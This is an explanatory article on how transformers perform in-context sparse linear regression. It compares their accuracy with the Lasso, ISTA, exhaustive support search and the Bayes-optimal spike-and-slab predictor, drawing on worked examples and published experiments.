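# Transformers performing in-context sparse recovery and Lasso regression

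## What is in-context sparse regression, and how do classical methods solve it?

In-context sparse regression is a prediction task that researchers use to study transformers, the neural networks behind large language models. Each prompt contains one small regression problem, made up of n example inputs with their labels and a query, which is a new input without a label. A linear rule connects inputs to labels, and most of its coefficients are zero. The transformer has to predict the query's label from the examples. Solving a new task from examples in the prompt, without updating the model's weights, is called in-context learning. Large language models do this when a user gives them a few French words with their English translations and then one more French word to translate.

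Regression is appealing because it is a much simpler setting than translation. Statisticians have worked on sparse linear problems for decades, so a transformer can be compared with good existing methods, above all the Lasso. The Lasso has no closed-form solution, so solvers repeat a simple step until the estimate stops changing, whereas a transformer answers after one pass through a fixed stack of layers. If the transformer is still about as accurate, its layers might be running the same steps as a Lasso solver, or they might be doing something better suited to the training data.

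### The prompt and the training tasks

A prompt has the form

(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …, xₙ, yₙ, x_query).

Each input xᵢ is a list of d numbers, and its label yᵢ is the inner product w*·xᵢ, plus noise in some versions of the task. The coefficient vector w* is fixed within a prompt but changes between prompts. Only s of its d entries are nonzero, and their positions form the support. With the inputs as the rows of a matrix X and the labels as a vector y, a noiseless prompt satisfies y = Xw*. The matrix X is called the measurement matrix, a term from signal processing, where each row describes one measurement of an unknown signal.

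Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) set the pattern for these experiments in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* They used d = 20 and s = 3. For every prompt they drew the inputs and a coefficient vector from a standard normal distribution, then set all but three randomly chosen coefficients to zero. They trained for 500,000 steps with 64 new prompts at each step, about 32 million in all, without repeating any. The model learned to minimise the squared error averaged over every prefix of the prompt. It predicts y₁ from x₁ alone, y₂ from the first pair and x₂, and so on, so a single trained model can predict from any number of examples up to the length of the training prompts. To speed up training, they began with prompts of 11 pairs whose inputs had only five non-zero coordinates. Every 2,000 steps they added a coordinate and two pairs, up to 20 coordinates and 41 pairs.

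Fresh tasks are needed to tell whether a model has done more than store its training problems. Garg and colleagues checked for this in the dense version of the task, in which all twenty coefficients are non-zero. Even the best match among 32 million stored coefficient vectors would give an error of around 0.2, on a scale where always answering zero scores 1. The trained model got below 0.001 with 40 examples. The sparse version leaves more room for memorization. Twenty positions allow only 1,140 supports of size three, so a training run with 32 million coefficient vectors would include each support about 28,000 times. A test prompt therefore has new coefficient values but a support the model has already seen, and a transformer could in principle store information about all the supports in its weights.

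*Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2026) describes a variation on this setup that uses a transformer without position information, so the order of the examples cannot matter. The fraction of zero coefficients differs from task to task. The score is the cosine similarity between the estimated and true coefficients on held-out tasks, with the Lasso as the baseline. The target is therefore the coefficients rather than the query's label, which a predictor can get right on average without producing a list of coefficients.

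### The parts of a transformer

A transformer processes the prompt as a sequence of vectors called tokens. Garg and colleagues gave each input and each label its own token. They padded each label with zeros to length d, then used a learned linear map to turn both inputs and labels into vectors of 256 numbers. Theoretical papers more often combine xᵢ and yᵢ into one token and put a zero where the query's label would go.

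The network is a stack of layers, and each layer has two parts. The one that moves information between tokens is attention. For a token with vector hᵢ it computes a weighted sum over tokens and adds the result to what was there:

hᵢ ← hᵢ + Σⱼ aᵢⱼ V hⱼ.

The weight aᵢⱼ depends on the inner product of Q hᵢ and K hⱼ, and training sets the matrices Q, K and V. A layer usually computes several such sums in parallel, called heads. In the GPT-2-type network that Garg's team used, the sum covers only the token itself and those before it, which makes it possible to train on all prefixes at once. Standard attention passes the inner products through the softmax function, which makes the weights positive and sum to 1. Theorists often simplify this step. The model in *Context Collapse* (2026), for instance, is a multi-layer linear transformer for regression prompts, with simplified attention.

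Attention should be useful here because, as *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026) points out, it computes products of its inputs, and a gradient step on a linear regression problem requires such products.

A small neural network called the MLP (multilayer perceptron) follows attention. It processes each token separately, using the same weights for all of them, and can apply nonlinear operations that a weighted sum cannot, such as replacing negative values with zero. Like attention's output, the MLP's output is added to the token's vector. These residual additions let a vector carry a running estimate from layer to layer, with each layer correcting it.

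A transformer's depth, or number of layers, limits how many successive corrections it can make. Garg's main model had 12 layers with 8 heads each, and 9.5 million parameters. If each layer performs one step of an iterative method, this model can perform 12 steps. The read-out then computes the predicted label as the inner product of the final vector at the query's position and a learned vector.

### Fewer examples than unknowns

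A prompt with n examples gives n equations in d unknown coefficients. When n is smaller than d, some non-zero vectors z satisfy Xz = 0, and adding any multiple of such a z to an exact fit gives another exact fit. Every exact fit is the sum of one particular solution and a vector that X maps to zero (Lu, 2026, *A First Course in Sparse Optimization*).

For example, a problem might have three coefficients and two examples, with inputs (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). If the true coefficients are w* = (0, 0, 2), both labels are 2. The coefficient vectors that fit both examples exactly are (2 − t, 2 − t, t), for any number t. For the query (1, 1, 0), the true label is 0, but these vectors predict 4 − 2t, so the examples alone allow any answer.

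Sparsity singles out w*, because if at most one coefficient may be nonzero, t has to be 2. Chou, Maly and Rauhut (2026), in *Compressive Sensing*, state that, in general, every s-sparse vector is the only s-sparse fit to its own labels exactly when any 2s columns of X are linearly independent. This requires at least 2s examples. In the small case, s is 1 and any two of the three columns are independent, so the minimum of two examples is enough.

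Methods for picking a fit differ in what they count as simple.

*Minimum-norm least squares* takes the exact fit with the smallest Euclidean length. When the rows of X are linearly independent, the solution is Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y. Along the line of exact fits above, the squared length is 2(2 − t)² + t², which is smallest at t = 4/3, so the method returns (2/3, 2/3, 4/3). All three coefficients are non-zero, and the prediction for the query is 4/3. Garg and colleagues treat the method as the optimal estimator for a different setting, in which all coefficients are non-zero draws from a normal distribution and the labels have no noise.

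*Ridge regression* drops the requirement of an exact fit and minimises ½‖y − Xw‖² + (μ/2)‖w‖², where a larger μ shrinks the coefficients more. It is the right method for dense normal coefficients with noisy labels. For sparse coefficients, it has the same weakness as the minimum-norm fit, which it approaches as μ goes to zero. At μ = 0.3, the example gives about (0.61, 0.61, 1.21), which is the minimum-norm answer scaled down by about a tenth, and no coefficient is exactly zero.

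*Exhaustive search over supports* tries every set of s positions, runs ordinary least squares on those positions alone, and keeps the set with the smallest error. In the example there are three sets to try, and only the third position fits both labels. For d = 20 and s = 3, the size of Garg's experiment, there are 1,140 sets, which a computer can search almost instantly. For d = 100 and s = 10 there are about 17 trillion, and the general problem is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method for it is known or expected. In Garg's experiment, then, computing time is no reason to prefer the Lasso to exhaustive search, and the Lasso is not the most demanding baseline for a transformer.

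*The Lasso* replaces the count of non-zero coefficients with the sum of their absolute values, ‖w‖₁. It minimises

½‖y − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖₁.

This function is convex, so any local minimum is a global one and solvers can find it efficiently. The absolute value also has a kink at zero, which produces exact zeros. On the line of exact fits, ‖w‖₁ equals 4 − t between t = 0 and t = 2 and 3t − 4 beyond that. Its lowest point is the corner at t = 2, where two coefficients are zero. The squared length is smooth there.

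With λ = 0.3 the Lasso returns (0, 0, 1.85). When w₁ and w₂ are zero, minimising (2 − w₃)² + 0.3w₃ gives w₃ = 1.85 and leaves the two residuals at 0.15 each. Moving w₁ or w₂ away from zero would reduce the squared-error term at a rate of 0.15 but add penalty at a rate of 0.3, so both stay at zero. The prediction for the query is 0, which is correct.

| Method | Coefficients | Prediction for (1, 1, 0) |
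|---|---|---|
| True rule | (0, 0, 2) | 0 |
| Minimum-norm least squares | (2/3, 2/3, 4/3) | 4/3 |
| Ridge, μ = 0.3 | (0.61, 0.61, 1.21) | 1.21 |
| Lasso, λ = 0.3 | (0, 0, 1.85) | 0 |
| Exhaustive search, s = 1 | (0, 0, 2) | 0 |

The Lasso looks slightly more accurate on this query than it does on some other inputs. For the input (0, 0, 1), the true label is 2 but the Lasso predicts 1.85, because the penalty removes some coefficients and also shrinks the ones it keeps. In this example the kept coefficient is 2 − λ/2 for every λ below 4, and the whole vector is zero for λ = 4 and above. A smaller λ shrinks the coefficients less, and as λ goes to zero the Lasso becomes basis pursuit, which picks the exact fit with the smallest ‖w‖₁. With noisy labels, a very small λ is a bad choice because the Lasso then fits the noise.

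Lu shows the same contrast at a larger scale, with a random matrix of 60 rows, a sparse vector of length 120 and no noise. Among the vectors that fit the data exactly, the one with the smallest Euclidean length is dense and far from the true vector, while the one with the smallest sum of absolute values closely matches it. This is a single example, but it is typical according to the theory below.

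The value of λ depends on how the squared error is scaled. Many authors and software packages divide it by the number of examples and minimise (1/2n)‖y − Xw‖² + α‖w‖₁, which corresponds to λ = nα in the notation used here. Garg's team tried five values of α and kept α = 0.01, which did best with ten examples. That is equivalent to λ = 0.1 at ten examples and 0.05 at five.

### Solving the Lasso one step at a time

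The standard elementary solver is ISTA, the iterative soft-thresholding algorithm. It exploits the fact that the Lasso is easy when there is only one coefficient. Suppose the task is to choose a number u so as to minimise

½(u − z)² + τ|u|,

where z is given and τ is positive. If the best u is positive, the derivative u − z + τ has to be zero there, so u = z − τ, which is possible only when z is larger than τ. By the same reasoning a negative solution is u = z + τ and needs z below −τ. When z lies between −τ and τ neither case can occur, and the minimum sits at the kink, u = 0. In one formula,

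S_τ(z) = sign(z) · max(|z| − τ, 0).

This is soft-thresholding, which moves z towards zero by τ and stops at zero if z would cross it. With τ = 0.3, the number 1 becomes 0.7 and the number −0.2 becomes 0.

The full Lasso does not split into separate problems of this kind, because the squared error ties the coefficients together through XᵀX. ISTA gets round this by replacing the squared error, at each step, with a simpler function that lies on or above it. Let wᵏ be the current estimate. The gradient of ½‖y − Xw‖² at that point is Xᵀ(Xwᵏ − y), and if L is the largest eigenvalue of XᵀX, then for every w

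½‖y − Xw‖² ≤ ½‖y − Xwᵏ‖² + (w − wᵏ)ᵀXᵀ(Xwᵏ − y) + (L/2)‖w − wᵏ‖².

The right-hand side treats every coefficient separately. Completing the square turns it into (L/2)‖w − z‖² plus a constant, where z = wᵏ − (1/L)Xᵀ(Xwᵏ − y) is the result of an ordinary gradient step. Add the penalty λ‖w‖₁, divide by L, and what remains is the one-coefficient problem d times over, with τ = λ/L. The new estimate is therefore

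wᵏ⁺¹ = S_{λ/L}( wᵏ − (1/L) Xᵀ(Xwᵏ − y) ).

Each iteration computes the residuals, takes a gradient step of size 1/L, and soft-thresholds every coefficient by λ/L. Because the right-hand side equals the squared error at wᵏ and is never below it elsewhere, no step can increase the Lasso objective. In the three-dimensional example, L is 3, and the estimates start at zero and approach (0, 0, 1.85).

The general name for this scheme is proximal gradient descent: a gradient step for the smooth part of the objective, then an exact solution of a small problem for the part with the kink. The step size 1/L is a safe choice. Chou and colleagues give a convergence condition that, translated into this notation, allows any fixed step below 2/L. (They leave out the factor ½ in the objective, so their λ is twice the one used here.)

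After k steps of ISTA, the objective exceeds its minimum by at most L‖w⁰ − ŵ‖²/(2k), where w⁰ is the starting point and ŵ the Lasso solution, so ten times the accuracy can take ten times as many steps. *Transformers with Signatures* (2026) uses this rate to prove that transformers can solve an in-context Lasso. Its iteration is the one above, but with features of the inputs in place of the inputs and an extra operation that clips every coefficient to a fixed range. FISTA, an accelerated form of ISTA, takes its gradient step from a point slightly beyond the current estimate, in the direction of the last move. This improves the bound from 1/k to 1/k² with hardly any extra work per step. Learned solvers, whose matrices and thresholds come from training data, are meant to need even fewer steps.

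Slow convergence is a much more serious problem for a twelve-layer network than for a classical solver, which can always run more steps.

### How many examples are enough?

Solving the Lasso is one thing, and it is another for the solution to be close to w*. The classical theory deals with this mainly through a property of X called restricted isometry. After a suitable rescaling of X, it asks that

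(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Xz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every vector z with at most a given number of non-zero entries. With fewer rows than columns, X must send some vectors to zero. The condition says that none of them is sparse, and that sparse vectors keep roughly their length. Two different s-sparse candidates differ by a vector with at most 2s non-zero entries, so if the condition holds at size 2s, their labels have to differ noticeably too.

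Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, prove that if δ < 1/3 at size 2s, basis pursuit recovers every s-sparse vector exactly from noiseless labels. The key step is to show that, under this condition, the s largest absolute entries of any nonzero h with Xh = 0 sum to less than the rest. Any other exact fit is w* + h for some such h. Adding h lowers ‖w‖₁ by at most the sum of |h| over the support of w* and raises it by the sum of |h| over all other positions, which is larger. So w* has the smallest ‖w‖₁ of all exact fits.

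The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Chou and colleagues report that δ < 1/√2, about 0.71, already suffices and that no larger constant works in general. The matrix in the small example does not meet this bound, since its δ at size 2 is about 0.75 under the most favourable scaling. Yet basis pursuit recovers every one-sparse vector from it, because the only vectors it sends to zero are the multiples of (1, 1, −1), where any one entry is smaller in absolute value than the other two combined. Testing whether a prompt's inputs satisfy the condition is also impractical at scale, because checking restricted isometry is NP-hard.

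The condition doesn't need to be checked when the entries of X are independent standard normal numbers, as in Garg's prompts, because it then holds with high probability once n exceeds a constant times s·log(d/s). The number of examples needed grows in proportion to the number of non-zero coefficients and only logarithmically with the number of candidates. Chou and colleagues give a lower bound of the same order for methods whose guarantees also cover noise and approximate sparsity, so no such method can improve on this number by more than a constant factor.

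Constants matter a good deal at d = 20 and s = 3, where s·log(d/s) is 5.7. *The Convex Geometry of Linear Inverse Problems* (2010) gives an explicit bound under which 2s·log(d/s) + 5s/4 + 1 random measurements suffice with high probability. That comes to about 16, close to the 20 at which sparsity is no longer needed. *Living on the edge* (Amelunxen, Lotz and colleagues, 2013) gives a sharper analysis, locating the point at which basis pursuit switches from almost always failing to almost always succeeding. In its simulations with d = 100, the predicted switch coincides almost perfectly with the line of 50% success. For d = 20 and s = 3, the formula gives about 8.6 examples. This is only a rough guide at such a small size, because the formula can overstate the true centre by up to five examples, the switch takes place over a range of about √d, or four to five examples, and the theorem's explicit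 error terms are larger than d itself. The Lasso curve should therefore fall steeply somewhere between five and a dozen examples, without a clean jump.

In-context learning also needs a weaker guarantee than the strongest of these theorems provide. Restricted isometry guarantees recovery of all sparse vectors for a single fixed X, whereas each prompt has its own X and a single w*, so recovery only has to succeed for that pair. Bandeira and colleagues distinguish these two kinds of guarantee, which require different numbers of examples for exhaustive search. Recovering every s-sparse vector takes 2s examples, or six when s is 3. For one w* and independent normal inputs, s + 1 noiseless examples, or four when s is 3, identify the support with probability one, because a wrong set of s columns almost surely cannot fit all s + 1 labels exactly. Between four examples and the eight or nine that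 basis pursuit typically needs, the prompt determines w*, but the Lasso often fails to recover it.

With noise, exact recovery is out of reach and the question becomes how fast the error falls. Suppose the noise has variance σ² and the inputs are standard normal. Each column of X then has a chance correlation with the noise of size about σ√n, and the largest of d such correlations is about σ√(2n·log d). To keep useless coefficients at zero, λ has to be roughly that large. The price is that each true coefficient shrinks by about λ/n, which is of order σ√(log d / n). Square this, add it up over the support, and the squared error of the Lasso is of order

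σ² · s·log(d) / n.

This is the standard rate, and a full proof needs a condition on X similar to restricted isometry. For standard normal inputs, the squared distance between estimated and true coefficients equals the expected squared error on a new noiseless label, so the rate also applies to the query prediction. If the support were known, least squares restricted to it would achieve σ²s/n, so the log d factor comes from having to find the support. Ordinary least squares on all d coefficients has an error of about σ²d/n once n is well above d. For d = 20 and s = 3, s log d is about 9, compared with 20 for d, so with noise and many examples, using sparsity reduces the error by perhaps a factor of two, before constants. The gains are larger in short prompts, where least squares has too few equations to determine the coefficients.

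## How accurate are transformers trained on sparse prompts?

With short prompts, a transformer trained on small noiseless sparse problems has roughly the same average error as the Lasso. With long prompts, its error is very small, but the Lasso's is smaller. Most of the evidence comes from experiments published between 2022 and 2024 with 20 input dimensions and three non-zero coefficients. The transformer did worse in one of these experiments than in the others.

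### The first experiment

In 2022, Garg and colleagues tested the model described above on new noiseless prompts. On a scale where always predicting zero gives an error of 1, the transformer's squared error with five examples was 0.58 and the Lasso's was 0.62. With ten examples, the transformer's error was 0.09 and the Lasso's was 0.08.

The transformer clearly uses sparsity, because minimum-norm least squares does far worse. With fewer examples than dimensions, least squares recovers only the part of w* that lies in the span of the example inputs. For normally distributed inputs, it misses on average a fraction 1 − n/d of the squared length of w*, which gives errors of 0.75 at five examples and 0.5 at ten.

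It is unclear whether the transformer or the Lasso is more accurate. Garg's team averaged over 1,280 test prompts. If a method's coefficients are off by a vector e, its error on a random query x is e·x, a normal variable whose square has a standard deviation of √2 times its mean. An average over 1,280 prompts therefore has a standard error of at least 4%, or about 0.025 for the Lasso at five examples, where the two methods' errors differ by 0.04. The estimate of that difference may be more precise if both methods were tested on the same prompts. At ten examples, rounding alone could account for most of the difference.

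Garg's team used the Lasso penalty α that did best at ten examples for every prompt length, so at five examples the Lasso was not tuned for that length. A larger penalty might have helped there, since five examples are usually too few for the Lasso to find w* and shrinking a bad estimate towards zero limits the error. The transformer's small lead at five examples is therefore weak evidence that it beats a well-tuned Lasso.

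### Repeats with other networks

Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, trained a network of the same size on the same task and tuned the Lasso on a separate batch of 1,280 prompts. They found that removing the position information transformers normally receive hardly changed the error at the prompt lengths used in training, up to 40 examples, and made the model much more accurate on longer prompts. They also trained single models on mixtures of tasks, such as dense and sparse regression. These did about as well on each task as models trained on that task alone, so a transformer doesn't need to be told in advance that the coefficients are sparse.

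Yang, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Looped Transformers are Better at Learning Learning Algorithms*, applied a single layer repeatedly, adding the original prompt before each pass. Their looped model has 0.79 million parameters, compared with 9.48 million for the standard transformer. On the sparse task, they trained it with 20 passes. With fewer than ten examples, it had a lower error than both the standard transformer and the Lasso. They chose the Lasso's α from the same five values as Garg's team and also ended up with 0.01.

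The table gives the errors that the two teams report as numbers, all for noiseless data with d = 20 and s = 3. The least-squares entries for five and ten examples come from the formula 1 − n/d.

| Examples | Standard transformer | Looped transformer | Lasso | Minimum-norm least squares | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.58 | – | 0.62 | 0.75 | Garg and colleagues |
| 10 | 0.09 | – | 0.08 | 0.50 | Garg and colleagues |
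| 40 | 0.0017 | 0.0006 | 0.0001 | 0 | Yang and colleagues |

At 40 examples, the standard transformer's error is about 13 times the Lasso's, and the looped model's is nearly five times the Lasso's. Least squares is exact, apart from rounding, because there are more equations than unknowns and no noise. Almost all of the Lasso's error comes from a penalty that is too large for prompts this long. With α = 0.01, the Lasso shrinks each of the three true coefficients by about 0.01, which alone produces a normalised error of about 0.0001. The networks have no penalty to reduce, and their errors level off at a small value instead of reaching zero.

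Yang's team also varied the number of non-zero coefficients, using 1, 3, 6, 9 and 12 out of 20. The looped model matched or beat the standard one at every level, and its advantage was largest on short prompts. They conjecture that looping favours simpler, sparser solutions. The looped model might instead do better because it runs more steps (30 passes in this experiment, compared with the standard model's 12 layers), and the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

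Attention doesn't seem to be essential either. In *Can Mamba Learn How to Learn?*, Park, Park and colleagues (2024) tested Mamba, a network that reads the prompt in order and keeps a running summary of fixed size, whereas a transformer can look back at every token. They trained models with 0.4 to 90 million parameters and compared the best ones at equal training computation. Mamba was about as accurate as the transformer on the standard regression tasks, including sparse regression with d = 20 and s = 3. They plot these results as curves but give no figures for the Lasso.

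A fixed-size summary can still hold all the information about the examples needed to compute the Lasso solution, which depends on them only through XᵀX and Xᵀy. For d = 20, these contain 230 distinct numbers however long the prompt is, and a network could update them as it reads. *Trained Mamba Emulates Online Gradient Descent in In-Context Linear Regression* (2025) gives a theoretical account of how Mamba learns to estimate w* from the prompt in dense regression, but it does not cover sparse coefficients.

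Park's team also tested transformers on sparse parity, in which each input is a list of ten values of +1 or −1 and the label is the product of two of them. Their transformers did no better than guessing, even with 24 layers and a million training steps, while a two-layer Mamba solved the task. In sparse regression each relevant coordinate is correlated with the label, but in parity no single coordinate is. Success at sparse regression therefore doesn't show that a transformer can find the few relevant coordinates in other tasks.

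### A weaker result with a different transformer

Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Statisticians*, trained a 12-layer transformer with 8 heads separately on each of five tasks. It matched the best standard method on four of them, including dense regression and linear classification. The fifth was sparse regression. With d = 20, s = 3 and ten examples per prompt, the transformer beat least squares but matched the Lasso for only some of the four penalties tested (α = 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001). The Lasso with the best of these penalties was more accurate than the transformer.

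With the usual loss, the trained network didn't beat least squares, so Bai's team added a second loss that pushed the vectors of the first five tokens, one layer before the end, to contain w* itself. They also trained for 2 million steps, compared with 300,000 for the other tasks.

The two papers' results for final accuracy are closer than this suggests, because Garg's transformer was also slightly less accurate than the Lasso at ten examples. It is harder to explain why Garg's model learned the task with an ordinary loss and Bai's did not, because the two set-ups differ in several ways at once.

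Bai's network uses ReLU instead of softmax in its attention, which sets negative inner products to zero, and divides the weights by the length of the sequence. It is also an encoder, so each token can attend to every other token, including later ones. This design worked well on the other four tasks, so it is not weak at regression in general. Bai's team also trained GPT-2-type models, but on mixtures of noise levels and mixtures of regression with classification. They did not compare softmax and ReLU attention on the sparse task while keeping everything else the same.

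Garg's training loss covers predictions of every label in the prompt, so a batch of 64 full-length prompts provides 2,624 prediction errors to learn from. Bai's covers only the query's label, so the same batch provides 64. *How Transformers Utilize Multi-Head Attention in In-Context Learning?* (2024), which trains transformers on noisy sparse regression, puts several queries after the same examples to make training more efficient. The closest thing to a test of the loss's effect is Bai's own fix, which added extra loss and longer training but kept the same architecture. The error fell, which suggests that the first attempt failed because of the training, not because the network was unable to represent a better method. But the two changes were made together, so their separate effects are unknown.

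Bai's team describe no curriculum, and their model uses vectors of 64 numbers, compared with 256 in Garg's. In dense regression, Garg's team found that without a curriculum the loss stays flat for a long time and then drops sharply. A model still on that plateau could look like Bai's first attempt. At d = 20, though, Garg's dense model reached about the same accuracy with and without the curriculum. Neither team tested the effect of curriculum or vector size on sparse prompts.

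The penalty is the least likely explanation. Garg's team tuned α at ten examples, the length of Bai's prompts, choosing among the powers of ten from 0.0001 to 1, which include all four of Bai's values. Both transformers were therefore compared with a Lasso tuned at least roughly for that length.

### Larger problems

There is much less evidence for larger d. Garg's team varied the dimension from 10 to 50 in dense regression. The error at 2d examples rose with the dimension and fell with model size, and at d = 50 without a curriculum, the loss barely changed in 500,000 steps. Sparse problems of that size would probably also need larger models or more careful training.

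The most direct result at d = 100 is in the 2026 paper *Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference*. It trains a network on 6,000 fixed tasks, 300 at each of 20 levels of sparsity, whereas Garg's model was trained on 32 million fresh ones. After 500 passes through the 6,000 tasks, the network came close to the Lasso in the cosine similarity between estimated and true coefficients. The Lasso scored close to 1 at all levels of sparsity, even when nearly every coefficient was non-zero. That would be impossible with far fewer examples than coefficients, so neither method had much need to exploit sparsity in this experiment. Cosine similarity also ignores the overall scale of the estimate, so it doesn't penalise the Lasso for shrinking all its coefficients by the same proportion.

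*Towards Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Test-Time Computing* (2025) changes the task by setting every non-zero coefficient to 1. An algorithm samples several candidate coefficient vectors from the transformer's output and can take a majority vote. The paper tests whether sampling more candidates helps, and it does not compare the results with the Lasso.

### What "matches the Lasso" can mean

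Nearly all of these results concern whether two methods have about the same average error when given the same number of examples. At ten examples, Garg's transformer and the Lasso do. The next section covers a separate question, the lowest error that any method could achieve.

Equal predictions on every prompt is a much stronger claim than equal average error. At ten examples, the root-mean-square error is 0.30 for the transformer and 0.28 for the Lasso. If their errors were always proportional and had the same sign, their predictions would be almost identical. If the errors were proportional but had opposite signs, the mean squared difference between the predictions would be (0.30 + 0.28)², or about 0.34, roughly four times the mean squared error of either method. The average errors are compatible with anything between these extremes.

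Panwar and colleagues came closer to testing this by giving the trained model many different queries after the same examples, then solving for the coefficient vector that its predictions implied. In dense regression, these vectors closely agreed with those of least squares and ridge regression. They ran the same kind of comparison on sparse prompts and show the implied coefficients in detail for one test function. With more than ten examples, the model picks out the non-zero positions.

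Any good sparse method should find the right positions at that length, so finding them is only weak evidence for the Lasso in particular. Prompts with four to eight examples would be a better test, because the Lasso often fails on them even though the examples determine w*. A transformer that made the same mistakes as the Lasso on the same prompts would be good evidence that it computes something similar.

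With *equal computation*, ISTA could run around 500,000 steps in place of the transformer's single forward pass. By a common rule of thumb, a forward pass takes two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, or about 400 million operations for 9.5 million parameters and the 21 tokens of a ten-example prompt. One ISTA step at this size takes about 800. Exhaustive search over all 1,140 supports needs well under a million operations. The looped transformer has fewer parameters but doesn't reduce computation, since it applies its layer 20 times, while the standard model has 12 layers.

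The transformer is efficient only in that it uses few successive stages, so a more informative comparison is with solvers limited to a few steps, including learned ones. *On the Learn-to-Optimize Capabilities of Transformers in In-Context Sparse Recovery* (2024) compares transformers with ISTA and LISTA, and a later section covers the results.

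## How far are trained transformers from the best possible predictor?

Trained transformers are far from the best possible predictor on short noiseless prompts. With five examples of a task that has three non-zero coefficients out of twenty, the best possible predictor makes no error, while Garg and colleagues' transformer had a normalised error of 0.58. The Lasso also does badly with so few examples, so matching it is a modest achievement. Newer transformers come much closer to the optimum on small problems with noisy labels and more data.

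### What training on squared error rewards

Suppose a model has read a prompt P and has to answer with a single number a. Several coefficient vectors may be compatible with the prompt, and they give the query different labels. If f stands for the query's true label, the average squared error over these possibilities is

E[(a − f)² | P] = (a − E[f | P])² + Var(f | P).

Only the first term depends on a, and it is zero when a equals E[f | P], the average label given the prompt. For a linear task this is ŵ·x_query, where ŵ is the posterior mean, the average of the possible coefficient vectors weighted by their probability given the examples. A predictor that always outputs this value is Bayes-optimal. Panwar and colleagues apply the argument separately to each prefix in the training loss, so the target is the posterior mean at every prompt length.

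*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) splits a model's total risk the same way, into the Bayes gap and the posterior variance. The Bayes gap is the mean squared distance between the model's predictions and the optimal ones, and a better architecture or more training can reduce it. Only more examples in the prompt can reduce the posterior variance.

The Lasso aims at something else. Suppose every coefficient had a Laplace prior, with density proportional to exp(−|w|/b), and the labels had normal noise of variance σ². The negative logarithm of the posterior density would then be, up to a constant,

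‖y − Xw‖²/(2σ²) + ‖w‖₁/b.

Multiplying by σ² gives the Lasso objective with λ = σ²/b, so the Lasso estimate is the most probable coefficient vector given the data and this prior. It differs from the optimal answer partly because it is the peak of the posterior, while the posterior mean minimizes expected squared error. The prior is also wrong for these tasks, because 17 of Garg's 20 coefficients are exactly zero and a Laplace variable almost never is.

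Suppose a single coefficient w is zero with probability 0.85 and standard normal otherwise, and we observe only z, which is w plus noise with standard deviation 0.3. The posterior mean of w is z/1.09 multiplied by the probability, given z, that w is non-zero.

| Observed z | Posterior mean | Soft-thresholding, τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.83 | 1.5 |

The posterior mean shrinks a doubtful value almost to zero and leaves a clear one nearly alone. Soft-thresholding subtracts the same amount from both.

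### The benchmark for three coefficients out of twenty

The optimum for Garg's task is easy to work out. Four noiseless examples are enough to identify the true support among the 1,140 possible ones, because any wrong set of three columns can produce only a three-dimensional subspace of label vectors, and the actual labels almost surely lie outside it.

With four or more examples, exhaustive search therefore recovers w* exactly, so the posterior variance and the lowest achievable error are both zero. Any error a transformer still makes is entirely Bayes gap, including the errors of Garg's transformer, 0.58 at five examples and 0.09 at ten. The Lasso's errors are similar and also entirely avoidable.

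With three or fewer examples, every possible support fits the data, so the optimal predictor has to average over all 1,140. At two examples, its error must lie between 0.33, the error of a predictor that already knows the support, and 0.90, the error of minimum-norm least squares. The optimal predictor's error reaches zero by four examples, well before the Lasso's error starts to fall steeply.

The search takes far less arithmetic than one forward pass of the transformer, so computational hardness doesn't explain the gap. The checks are also independent, so they don't need many successive steps. The network may still be too narrow to hold 1,140 residuals at once, and training might not find weights that carry out the search.

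Limited precision may explain part of the gap at five examples. Exact search relies on noiseless labels, and with so many candidates some wrong supports nearly fit. By a rough calculation, noise of a little over 1% of a typical label at five examples lets an average of one seriously wrong support fit better than the true one. At four examples, less than 0.1% is enough. The standard transformer of Yang and colleagues was still off by about 4% of a typical label with 40 examples. If its internal calculations are no more precise than that, it can't reliably distinguish the supports at five examples. At ten examples it could, because the only wrong supports that are hard to rule out leave out a very small coefficient, and choosing one of those adds little error, so the error of 0.09 at ten examples needs another explanation.

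Panwar and colleagues suggest that limited network capacity could explain cases of this kind. They note that small transformers trained on dense regression behave like gradient descent, and conjecture that gradient descent is the best approximation to Bayesian inference that such a network can implement. On sparse tasks, the best approximation might be something like a few steps of a Lasso solver. Nobody has tested this by checking whether the error on prompts of four to ten examples falls from the Lasso's level towards zero in larger networks.

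### Noisy labels and the spike-and-slab prior

With noise, no support fits the data exactly, so the optimal predictor has to average over all possible supports, weighted by their probability. Statisticians usually describe such problems with a spike-and-slab prior, under which each coefficient is zero with probability 1 − q (the spike) and otherwise comes from a broad distribution (the slab), here a standard normal. The number of non-zero coefficients varies between tasks, whereas Garg's team fixed it at three.

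Kumar, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Spike-and-Slab Posterior Sampling in High Dimensions*, write out the posterior for this prior. It is a mixture of normal distributions, one for each support S, so its mean is a weighted average:

ŵ = Σ_S p(S | X, y) · m_S.

The vector m_S is the best estimate if S is the true support. It equals (X_SᵀX_S + σ²I)⁻¹X_Sᵀy on the positions in S and zero elsewhere, which is ridge regression on those columns with μ = σ². The weight of a support is proportional to a product of three factors:

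p(S | X, y) ∝ (q/(1 − q))^|S| · det(A_S)^(−1/2) · exp(½ b_SᵀA_S⁻¹b_S),

with A_S = X_SᵀX_S/σ² + I and b_S = X_Sᵀy/σ².

- The power of q/(1 − q) is the prior's preference for small supports. With q = 0.15, each additional position multiplies the weight by about 0.18.
- The determinant is a charge for flexibility. A larger support can produce a wider range of labels, so it gives less probability to the labels that actually occurred.
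- The exponential rewards fit. Its exponent is the amount by which ridge regression on S lowers its objective, compared with setting all coefficients to zero, divided by σ².

Suppose there are ten examples, the noise has standard deviation 0.5, and S gains one useless position. This multiplies the prior factor by 0.18 and the determinant factor by about 0.2. A chance correlation with the noise usually raises the exponential by less than a factor of two, so the larger support loses most of its weight. If the added position has a sizeable true coefficient, the exponential increases by more than enough to offset both reductions.

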